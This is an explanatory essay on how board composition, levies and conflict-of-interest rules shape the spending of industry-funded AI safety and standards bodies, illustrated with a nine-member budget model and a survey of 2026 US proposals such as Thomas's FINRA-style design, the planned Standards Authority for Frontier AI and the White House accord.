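# Who sits on the boards of industry-funded AI safety bodies, and how that affects what they spend money on

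## How a board's membership can steer an industry-funded budget

Many industries, including brokerage, power, farming and bookmaking, fund bodies that regulate them, test their products or study the harm those products do. AI companies may soon do the same. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of US brokers. A board usually decides how such a body spends its money. When the companies that fund the body also choose some of the board's members, the rules for filling seats may affect what the body funds.

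### Levies and other ways to pay

A levy is a compulsory charge on the firms in an industry, set aside for a stated purpose. Under Britain's economic crime levy, for example, businesses covered by the money-laundering rules pay an amount that depends on their revenue band. The UK government raised the rates for several bands from April 2026, aiming for no business to pay more than 0.1% of its revenue.

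Unlike general taxation, a levy is earmarked. *Authorising the charging of fees and levies*, guidance for people who draft laws from New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, describes a levy as money from a particular group, or "club", for a particular objective. A government can spend ordinary tax revenue on whatever its priorities are that year. Levies can still be classed as taxes. In Australia every levy is a tax and needs a tax Act, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *What is the Australian Government Charging Policy?*, though the government books a levy as non-tax revenue if it recovers no more than the cost of regulating the payers. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2019) counts as taxes the levies that fund the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which compensates customers of financial firms, because the main benefit goes to those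 customers and to the industry at large, and only a little to the firm that pays.

To decide whether a charge is a fee, the Office for National Statistics asks whether the public body does real work in return, whether the charge is in proportion to the cost and whether the payer benefits directly. Driving test charges meet these criteria, but visa charges don't, because the Home Office deliberately charges more than visas cost and spends the surplus on other things, such as keeping drugs out of the country. By the same criteria, an AI company that paid for a test of its own model would be paying a fee, while a law that made every developer help fund research on hazards none of them had asked about would be imposing a levy.

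Whether a charge is compulsory matters more to a board than its legal name, because firms that dislike a decision can stop paying a voluntary contribution. They cannot withhold a levy, though they can still lobby for a lower rate. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) treats a charge as compulsory if a government has used its power to make anyone who carries out a certain activity pay it. By that test, dues to a private body are compulsory if the law bars non-members from the trade, and voluntary if a company can resign and keep operating.

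### The composition rule

A composition rule sets out who may sit on a board, in what numbers, and who nominates, appoints and removes them. An industry member works for or represents the firms that fund the body. A public member represents people outside the industry, such as patients or users. An independent member has no material financial tie to the funding firms, as the body's own rules define such ties. These definitions differ, so a retired executive can count as independent at one body and as industry at another.

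| Part of the rule | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seat numbers | Industry outvoting everyone else by count alone | Who fills the other seats |
| Definition of independence | Payers' employees sitting as outsiders | Consultants, former staff and holders of company grants, unless the text names them |
| Nomination | Payers writing the shortlist, if they have no seats on the nominating committee (the group that puts names forward) | A committee that asks the payers for suggestions |
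| Appointment | A plainly unsuitable choice, if an outside authority must approve it | An authority that sees only the names on the list |
| Removal | Dismissal of a member for an unwelcome vote, if the rule demands a stated cause | A quiet refusal to reappoint |
| Terms | The need to please whoever reappoints, if members serve once only | Hopes of an industry job afterwards |
| Quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid decision) | A handful of industry members deciding alone, if some independents must be present | A bloc that stays away so that nothing can pass |
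| Committee seats | Industry control of the finance or research committee | Informal work by the chair and staff |

Each part of a board's composition rule has little effect without the others. A board on which independents hold most of the seats, but serve two-year terms that the payers renew, is less independent than its seat count suggests. Many industry bodies also answer to a higher authority. A self-regulatory organization, a private body that an industry funds to write and enforce its rules, usually works under a supervisor, the government agency that can approve, change or reject what it does. A supervisor with power over the composition rule can undo a bad one if it chooses to review it.

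### Conflict-of-interest devices

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote guidelines for public officials that cover most of the devices used to manage conflicts of interest. The guidelines define a conflict of interest as a clash between public duty and private interests that could improperly influence how an official does the job (OECD, 2003). Industry board members fit this definition awkwardly, because their ties to the funders are the reason they have seats, so the devices can only limit the influence of those ties.

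Disclosing board members' interests lets colleagues and outsiders discount what those members argue, and a member who must publish a shareholding may sell it first. But disclosure doesn't ensure that people discount enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally gave biased advisers too much credit even after learning of the bias, and that disclosure could make the advice worse because advisers who had disclosed felt freer to exaggerate. The people who review disclosures also have interests. In an experiment modelled on US rules for federally funded research, Bruton and Sacco found that reviewers' assessments tended to follow either their own interests or those of their institution.

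Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision in which they have an interest, and the OECD guidelines recommend it where an official cannot give the interest up. It suits a narrow conflict, such as a grant to the member's own employer, but not a whole budget, because every industry member may have a stake in the same budget lines. It also does not undo what a member told colleagues before leaving the room. Restricting a member's access, which slides by the OECD (2026) list alongside recusal, goes a little further.

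A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass between holding an industry job and a board seat, in either order. It prevents direct moves but does nothing about old friendships and habits of thought, and a member who expects an industry job in three years can vote with that job in mind. Someone also has to check that members comply. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 75% of OECD member countries have cooling-off rules for public officials, but only 14% track where ministers go afterwards.

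An outright bar keeps anyone with a tie listed in the rule off the board. It is the surest protection against an employee's vote, but probably also the one with the greatest drawback, because it shuts out people who know the products from the inside. The 2003 guidelines warn that overly strict rules may deter people from seeking office. A bar also misses any tie the rule does not list.

All of these devices depend on enforcement. In 2025, countries met on average 85% of the OECD's criteria for conflict-of-interest rules, but only 42% of its criteria for applying them in practice. Only 21% of countries had verified at least 60% of the declarations that officials filed. These figures cover governments, not private boards, but a board that enforces its own rules has no obvious reason to do better.

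### From seats to spending

Suppose a researcher asks an industry-funded body to pay for a study whose results might force companies to hold back a product. The body's funders can influence the decision to fund it at several points, of which the board's vote is the most visible.

The first influence on the budget comes before the board meets, when its independent members are chosen. Whoever selects them can look for people who meet the definition of independence and already share the funders' views, so nobody has to pressure them afterwards. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who sit on the board that Meta launched to oversee its social media platforms, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an oversight body should control its own membership. This takes the choice away from the funders, but a board that picks its own successors may keep choosing people like its current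 members.

The board then hires a director, who hires the staff who draft the budget and choose contractors. A director who owes the job to industry members can issue a call for proposals so narrow that the study does not qualify. A laboratory that hopes for another contract next year also has some reason to avoid awkward questions.

To judge the proposal, members need to know how the product works and whether anyone has already run a similar study inside a company. Often only the companies can tell them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this information gap, fast innovation and concentrated resources as reasons AI is especially prone to capture. Over long contact, officials can also come to think like the people they deal with and find it hard to imagine another approach. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this cultural capture, a term they take from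 their contributor James Kwak.

A chair or finance committee that controls the agenda can also keep the study from coming before the board, or can present the whole budget as one package to accept or refuse. Members who would have voted for the study then never get the chance. The number of seats each group holds decides the outcome only if the study comes to a vote.

Payers of a voluntary contribution can also pay less the next year or stop paying. Often they don't have to, because a board that expects trouble cuts back the study in advance. Carpenter and Moss distinguish threats from implicit bribes, describing an official under threat as someone who might want to serve the public but is deterred by fear of retaliation. Yoshino and Lemos accordingly want funding that a company cannot take back over decisions it dislikes. A levy prevents payers from withholding money but leaves them the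 other means of influence described above.

### Capture, and what it is not

This outcome is usually called capture, and the idea is much older than the economic theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that such a commission would lean more toward the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that writers have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

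The economic theory of capture dates from 1971, when George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Firms want to use the government's power to coerce to win subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long, which made trucks weaker competitors to the railroads. The article that made capture famous never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

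An essay on the economics site ProMarket, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss object mainly that Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any rule benefits someone, so a search for winners is bound to succeed. They define capture more strictly, as occurring when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

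Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. If it is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. If it is weak, the regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it could. Stigler worried about barriers against new firms, and Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Either kind could harm a research budget. The board might underfund studies of risk, or it might pay for standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet.

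Industry capture is a lasting shift in a body's decisions away from its stated purpose and toward the interests of the industry it oversees or studies. This definition is adapted to include the many industry-funded bodies that do not regulate anyone. It refers to a body's stated purpose instead of "the public interest" because the public interest is hard to define; Carpenter has suggested on ProMarket that one might read the public interest from statutes for the same reason. The definition does not require intent, since a budget can drift for years without anyone having planned it. This makes the term easier to apply and the accusation milder.

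Having industry people on a board does not by itself show that industry has captured it. An engineer from one of the companies may show that half of a proposed study repeats finished work, and the independent members may cut that half because the engineer is right. The resulting budget looks the same as if industry had outvoted them. The difference is whether the independent members could check the engineer's claim and were free to reject it. A body that wants company engineers' knowledge without giving them votes can put them on an advisory committee instead of the board, but it still depends on their advice.

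### A nine-member board

The figures in this example are invented. A board of nine divides 100 million between tools that the companies that fund it want and research that could delay those companies' products. Each industry member wants the research to get 20 million, and each independent member wants it to get 60 million. Any member may propose a split, and a simple majority decides.

Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The first is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each member has one favourite amount and likes a budget less the further it rises above or falls below that amount. The second is that voting is sincere, meaning members vote for whichever of two budgets they prefer, without bluffing or trading favours.

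When the nine favourite amounts are ordered from lowest to highest, the fifth is the median, and no other amount can beat it in a vote. This is the median voter theorem. The median member can form a majority of five with the four members ranked above to defeat any lower amount, or with the four ranked below to defeat any higher one. Research therefore gets 20 million when industry holds five seats and 60 million when it holds four. A compromise at 40 million would fail in either case because the majority can pass the amount it prefers.

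The jump is this large because the members of each camp all want the same amount. If industry members' preferred research budgets ranged from 10 to 30 million and independents' from 50 to 70 million, the same one-seat change would raise research spending from 30 million to 50 million.

Suppose next that industry holds four of the nine seats and can veto candidates for the five independent seats. The median member is now the independent who wants to spend the least on research, so industry needs only one independent who shares its views. If it approves four people who want 60 million and a fifth who wants 30 million, research gets 30 million. If the fifth agrees with industry on 20 million, the budget is the same as under an industry majority, even though the published list shows five independents and four industry members. The veto can also help industry when no such candidate is available.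 With the ninth seat empty, the board can split four to four, and if the rules then carry over last year's budget, industry will be content to leave the seat empty whenever that budget suited it.

In the final case, the payers can withdraw. The five independents again want 60 million for research, but all the payers will leave if it gets more than 35 million. Members now have to consider how the payers will react, so the assumption of sincere voting no longer holds. The independents know that voting for 60 million would leave the body with nothing, so they settle for 35 million, and industry wins without a majority. The threat is weaker when payers cannot act together. If only one company would leave, taking a quarter of the money, the board could give research 60% of the remaining 75 million, or 45 million, which is more than research would get if the board gave in.

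| Board | Research (millions) | Tools (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Five industry, four independent | 20 | 80 |
| Four industry, five independent | 60 | 40 |
| Four industry, five independent, industry approves one who wants 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Four industry, five independent, all payers leave above 35 | 35 | 65 |

Who can propose the budget split also matters. If only an industry-controlled finance committee can propose one, and research gets nothing if the board refuses it, the committee can offer 20 million, and five independents who want 60 million will accept it over zero. Recusal can strengthen the independents, who choose 60 million if four industry members have to withdraw. But if a fifth member also has to withdraw, a board with a quorum of five cannot decide anything.

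### The problem of proof

In real cases, an observer can see who holds the seats and what the body spends, but not the amount each member favours. Comparing the budget of a body that industry dominates with that of one it doesn't therefore can't show, on its own, that board membership caused the difference. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a chapter of the same book, describes a similar weakness in several generations of research on regulators. That research found that decisions partly matched the industry's wishes, but it seldom ruled out other explanations, such as the public and the industry having wanted the same thing.

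Bodies with different board members usually differ in other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of membership on spending. If a law tells a farm body to promote milk, the body will probably have dairy farmers on its board and advertising in its budget, and its purpose could explain both. A government that has lost patience with an industry may introduce independent members, a compulsory levy and a wider remit all at once. If spending on harms then rises, the new members may have had little to do with it. Comparisons can also mislead because companies may be most willing to accept an independent majority at a body whose budget is too small to trouble them.

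Carpenter and Moss would expect anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show intentional action by the industry that could plausibly have caused much of the shift. Few accounts of an industry-funded board are likely to meet all three requirements. The cleanest test would be a change to one body's rule on board composition while its purpose and funding stayed the same, but reforms seldom change only one thing. Comparing members of the same board avoids some of this difficulty because they all work under the same law and budget, though members with industry ties may also know more about the subject. The most helpful records would be lists of proposals that staff or committees rejected before any vote, but bodies have the least reason to keep these.

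## Plans for an industry-funded AI standards body in the United States

The United States does not yet have an industry-funded AI standards body, so there is no spending to compare with the makeup of its board. The plans for one all date from 2026 and come from a law student, Google, the scientist who then ran Google's AI laboratory, the Treasury Secretary, and three rival AI companies acting together. Most would have the industry fund the body, but the plans differ on who would choose its board and whether it would have legal backing.

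### The proposals of April to July 2026

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed the first plan in April. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argued that competition was pushing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to cut back on safety. A company that tests for longer releases its model later and loses customers to rivals that didn't wait. Under his plan, Congress would require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organization, and a new government agency would have the final say over its rules. Thomas wanted to build on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that already included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI. The board would have a seat for each member company, along with independent directors approved by the agency. Fees from the companies would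 cover the budget.

Google followed in June with *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. The white paper cites FINRA, the electric grid's reliability body, the American Medical Association and the state bar associations as precedents. Those organizations fill their boards in very different ways, so it is unclear from these precedents who would run a FARO. A critical analysis in Tech Policy Press described a board of independent and industry representatives. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), says the audits that a FARO verified would be voluntary.

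On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a personal essay calling for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, with a majority-independent board that included winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He also proposed seats for representatives of open-source AI, as SiliconANGLE reported, and expected companies to supply most of the hardware and technical talent.

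In-kind help could shape spending without appearing in any budget. If a company lends engineers for cyber tests, the board can't move them to another study without the company's agreement, as it could with money.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the essay "thoughtful", Fortune (2026) reported, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and usually an opponent of tech regulation, preferred its plan to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration. In August, after the essay came out, Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and he now chairs Google DeepMind.

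Within days of the essay, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. Later that month, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, criticized the proposals so far for containing little of the institutional detail that would determine whether such a body succeeded, and offered a much fuller design.

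### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

According to the press report that Stan summarised, the federal plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to a standards body of their own. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies had held talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Meta stayed outside, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

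Only some details of the plan have a named source. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was tentative, and the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Stan lists three tasks from the reports that followed: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. How the Authority would enforce any of this remained open.

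By 6 December 2026 there was no sign that the Authority had launched. No board, chief executive or funding agreement had been made public, so outsiders did not know who would appoint the board or how the companies would share the cost.

Without statutory backing, the body would depend on voluntary contributions, and it would start with three contributors. The number matters because each company's threat to leave is stronger when there are fewer of them. In the invented budget from the previous section, independents might control the board and want to give research 60% of 100 million. If one of *n* equal payers left and research kept its 60% share, research would get 60 × (1 − 1/*n*) million, which is 40 million with three payers, 50 million with six and 55 million with twelve. Any one of three payers could therefore threaten to leave unless research were held just below 41 million, and the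 independents would do better to give in than to be left with 40 million. If there were twelve payers, one company could not push research much below 55 million. Unequal shares would make matters worse, because a company that paid half the budget could push research down to about 30 million.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

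The accord creates no common body or fund. Each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its own board of directors oversee all this. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

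The companies had no deadlines until December. After meeting the administration's AI task force on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

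The accord's board committees are called independent, like the majorities in the other plans, but their members are company directors, who are elected by shareholders and owe their duties to the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Such a committee might still take an auditor's warning seriously, since a disaster would hurt the company too, but it has much less reason to pay for research into harms that would fall on other people.

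The auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid the agencies rating their bonds, an arrangement that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They were writing about FINRA-style plans, but the comparison fits the accord better because each company picks its own auditor there.

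The signers also agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards together. This overlaps with the planned Authority's main task, and the commitment lists only the companies as participants.

### The boards compared

| Plan | Who would pay | Who would sit on the board | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Developers, through fees | One member per company, plus independents | A new agency approves independents and has the final say on rules |
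| Google, June | Industry | Independent and industry representatives | A federal agency supervises |
| Hassabis, July | Industry | An independent majority, with leading technical experts and open-source representatives | Federal supervision |
| Bessent, July | Industry, if it follows FINRA | Not known | Reports to the SEC |
| Thomas, July | Providers of computing power | Industry members whom developers elect, and two or three more independents than industry members | A supervisor can veto candidates and must approve the budget |
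| Standards Authority, September | Not announced | Not announced | None planned |
| White House accord, September | Each company, for its own auditor | No common board | A task force meets the companies |

The plans that came closest to action, the Authority and the accord, have the least to show about independent members.

### Thomas's design

In April, Thomas wanted a seat for every member company. By July, Thomas thought this would make the board too large and let single firms push rules that suited only them. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. If each had a seat, the board would need fourteen independents to outnumber them by two, for a total of 26. Under the July design, members instead elect a smaller group of industry governors. Thomas concedes that politics may require a seat for each founder at first, and would have the statute switch to elections once membership passes a set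 number.

Thomas does not specify a voting method, which matters with so few voters. If twelve companies each cast one vote for each of five seats, any seven that agree can fill all five. Companies may also vote together because one owns part of another. Google, for example, is a large investor in Anthropic. Thomas counts on the independents to resist such blocs.

Only members could vote. Thomas would begin with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that only a handful of models on the market reach. The supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favour. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would have no vote.

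Independents would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and the margin determines whether they must be unanimous to outvote a united industry. With five industry governors and seven independents, the board has twelve members and a majority is seven, so the independents need every one of their votes. If one sides with industry, the vote ties at six–six and the motion fails. With eight independents, the board has thirteen members and a majority is still seven, so the independents can lose one vote and win. In either case, industry needs two independents to join it to pass a measure of its own. These results hold for any number of industry seats.

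An independent governor would go through four steps:

1. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate.
2. A majority of the industry governors must support the candidate.
3. A majority of the sitting independent governors must also do so.
4. The supervisor may veto the choice, though it need not confirm it.

Governors would then serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The first independents would have to be chosen differently, since there would be no sitting independents to vote. Thomas would have the statute either name them or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

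The money would come from a levy on providers of computing power. Providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its share. Some concentration of funding would remain, because Google sells computing power as well as training models and would be both a large payer and a voter. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a share of spending on computing. The minimum would protect the body's total funding but not any particular item in its budget, which the body would draw up and the supervisor would approve.

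Much of that budget would go on staff. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so two hundred of them would cost $200 million before computing time. Staff would draft the rules and run the tests. The board would settle disputes and approve rules, but would not propose them. Member companies would also lend people to the committees that write the rules. Independent governors might therefore hold most of the votes on rules that industry employees had largely written.

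### Would double approval find strong independents?

Thomas calls approval from both industry and the sitting independents the most reliable way to find independents whom industry respects. If only industry had a veto, it could reject candidates until it got a compliant one. Under this rule, most of the sitting independents must also approve, so they can refuse a candidate who would weaken them.

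The two groups do not have equal power, however, because industry governors help choose the independents, who have no say over who represents industry. If industry governors dislike every nominee, they can also leave seats empty as independents' terms end. Two empty seats would leave a board of five industry governors and seven independents evenly split, and three would do the same to a board that began with eight independents. Thomas does not say whether a departing governor would stay until a successor arrived, but such a rule would remove most of the advantage of waiting.

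Suppose a board has reached a five-five split between industry governors, who again want 20 million for research, and independents, who want 60 million. Research got 35 million last year, and that amount stands until a majority changes it. An eleventh governor would be the median member, so the budget would move to whatever amount that governor favoured. Industry will not approve anyone who wants more than 35 million, because it is better off with the seat empty, and the independents will not approve anyone who wants less. So only a candidate who wants exactly 35 million can be approved, and the budget would stay the same.

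The range widens if the empty seat hurts both sides. If each group would give up 10 million to end the deadlock, candidates who want between 25 and 45 million can be approved. Thomas's design creates some pressure of this kind because the supervisor could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline, and industry would usually prefer a working board to that. But this threat applies only to rules, so a deadlocked board could still leave a research budget unchanged.

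Real candidates do not announce a preferred amount, so governors would judge them by their records. Industry governors would have a reason to vote against someone who had publicly criticised a developer, but neither group would have much reason to object to someone who had said little about AI. Double approval therefore seems more likely to select cautious people than friends of industry. Whether those cautious people would also be weak depends a good deal on the first group of independents, since a strong group can keep rejecting weak successors and a weak one probably won't.

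Even well-chosen governors could become less independent if they can serve a second term under the same procedure, because they would need the industry governors' votes to stay. A single long term would avoid this. So would a rule that let the supervisor or a court fill any seat still empty after, say, six months, but that would let the government choose the governor.

### Industry money and the writing of standards

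Nguyen and colleagues doubt that any allocation of board seats is enough to protect public priorities. They note that FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, yet concerns persist about what they call "composition drift", in which shifting conflicts of interest among the public's representatives move a board away from those priorities. For example, a public governor might take on consulting work or begin to hope for a company job, and the published number of public seats would stay the same.

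Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work and the money three ways. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for writing the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering association. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND, which has experience of classified work, alongside a civil-rights nonprofit. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for studies of effects on rights such as privacy. Protected funding would directly affect spending because the board could not redirect money set aside by the charter, even if it outvoted a member from a privacy group every year.

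Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a source for the neutral money. Congress could supply it, but Thomas regards congressional appropriations as too unstable to rely on. A compulsory levy would be steadier, but it would seem to break Nguyen and colleagues' rule that no dollar an AI company generates should influence the standards. Thomas thinks money loses most of its influence once payers can't withhold it, while Nguyen and colleagues want industry money kept out of standard-setting even then.

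Thomas answers the general charge of capture by arguing that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and that a supervised body would move some of that influence into a formal process with public comment. The argument is fair, but it applies only to a body that publishes its proposals and answers to an agency, so it doesn't support an Authority without government oversight.

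### Voluntary membership

In September, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reported. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm. Thomas had argued against voluntary regimes in April. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A voluntary standards body would face the same problem, because it could keep only rules that its least willing member would accept.

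Supporters can reply that a voluntary body can start now, while Congress may take years. For this reason, Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary tests and make them compulsory later. Thomas thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary body of developers and shield it from competition law by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that met the body's standards.

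A drawback of starting early is that it would give the founders lasting influence over the board. Thomas expects the developers that join first to set norms that last once the law recognises the body, and counts this as a reason for them to join. The founders who write the first rule on board composition might choose the first independent members, who would help choose the next ones. Congress might later find it easier to recognise the existing board than to replace it.

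### The president's influence

A government-appointed board would avoid some of these problems, but Thomas objects that it would be vulnerable to pressure from the president. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, Thomas writes, citing *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court case over the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The president could immediately fire an agency head who approved an unwelcome study, but could not fire the governors of a private nonprofit if only their own board could remove them.

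This protects the governors' jobs more than their decisions. The supervisor in Thomas's plan would answer to the president, and it could veto candidates, approve the budget, impose sanctions on the body and write rules. Thomas would limit the subjects those rules could cover, require public comment and stated reasons, and let the courts review them. The plan sets no comparable limits on the supervisor's power over candidates and the budget. A president who could not dismiss a governor could still have the supervisor reject successive nominees, or hold up the budget until the body dropped a research programme.

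Thomas would build the supervising agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates AI models, and keep it in the Commerce Department. The SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks the expertise to test a model for biological threats. Thomas admits that Commerce leans toward industry, so if the board gave in to the companies, the agency meant to correct it might well agree with them.

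### Who counts as independent in AI

FINRA treats a governor as independent if he or she has no material business relationship with a member firm, a definition Thomas cites. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and a retired judge or an economics professor may have no dealings with any of them. An AI body with a dozen members would also find such people, but few of them would know how to test a frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues describe people with that skill as the scarcest resource and say they have increasingly moved into private companies.

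| Tie to a developer | Would a "material business relationship" test catch it? |
|---|---|
| Current consulting fees | Yes, if they are large enough to count as material |
| Shares kept after leaving a job there | Only if the rule treats shares as a business relationship |
| Employment that ended years ago | Only if the rule sets a cooling-off period |
| A university post that depends on a company's grants or free computing | Perhaps not, if the money goes to the university |
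| Work at a nonprofit that needs access to the company's models | Probably not, if no money changes hands |
| Hope of a job there later | No |

Stock in a company that has not yet listed on an exchange can be hard to sell, so a rule requiring people to sell it may exclude some who would gladly comply. Anthropic has issued a prospectus for a public offering, and a listing would make its shares easier to sell. But ordinary investment funds would then hold the shares too, so a rule that barred every holder would exclude nearly anyone with a pension. A usable rule would need a minimum value for holdings and a provision for shares held through funds.

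Past employment at AI developers is harder to avoid among the field's top researchers. Hassabis wanted Turing Award winners on the board, and three researchers shared the 2018 prize for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for a decade, and Yann LeCun worked at Meta for longer. Only Yoshua Bengio has not spent years working for a frontier developer. Former employees can still be critical of the industry, as Hinton's public warnings about AI since leaving Google show, so a lifetime bar would exclude some critics as well as supporters.

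Many nonprofit evaluators, which seem the natural source of independent board members, depend on developers for access to models. Companies now grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to Nguyen and colleagues. An evaluator that accepts no payment can still lose its work if it offends a developer. Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. A board could also require members to declare their reliance on access, which a purely financial definition of ties would not.

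Some officials have seen evaluators' beliefs as a threat to their independence. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that they distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. These evaluators could pass the usual test of independence, which concerns financial ties to the companies that pay, but a supervisor with an unrestricted veto could still reject them. However, board members who all came from one movement might share its blind spots about what to fund.

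Thomas would ease the shortage by asking for less technical skill. Governors need to understand AI, but they mainly need judgment and the ability to question reluctant experts, and Thomas compares the ideal candidate to an activist investor. Lowering the technical requirement considerably widens the pool of candidates, but it also makes governors depend more on their staff, some of whom will have come from the companies and may want to go back. Nguyen and colleagues hope that stable careers and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could turn evaluation into a lasting profession. An engineer who accepted a two-year ban on joining a developer could be giving up $2 million, at Thomas's figure of $1 million a year, so a strict ban would probably have to come with high pay.

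## AI bodies paid by developers but not run by them

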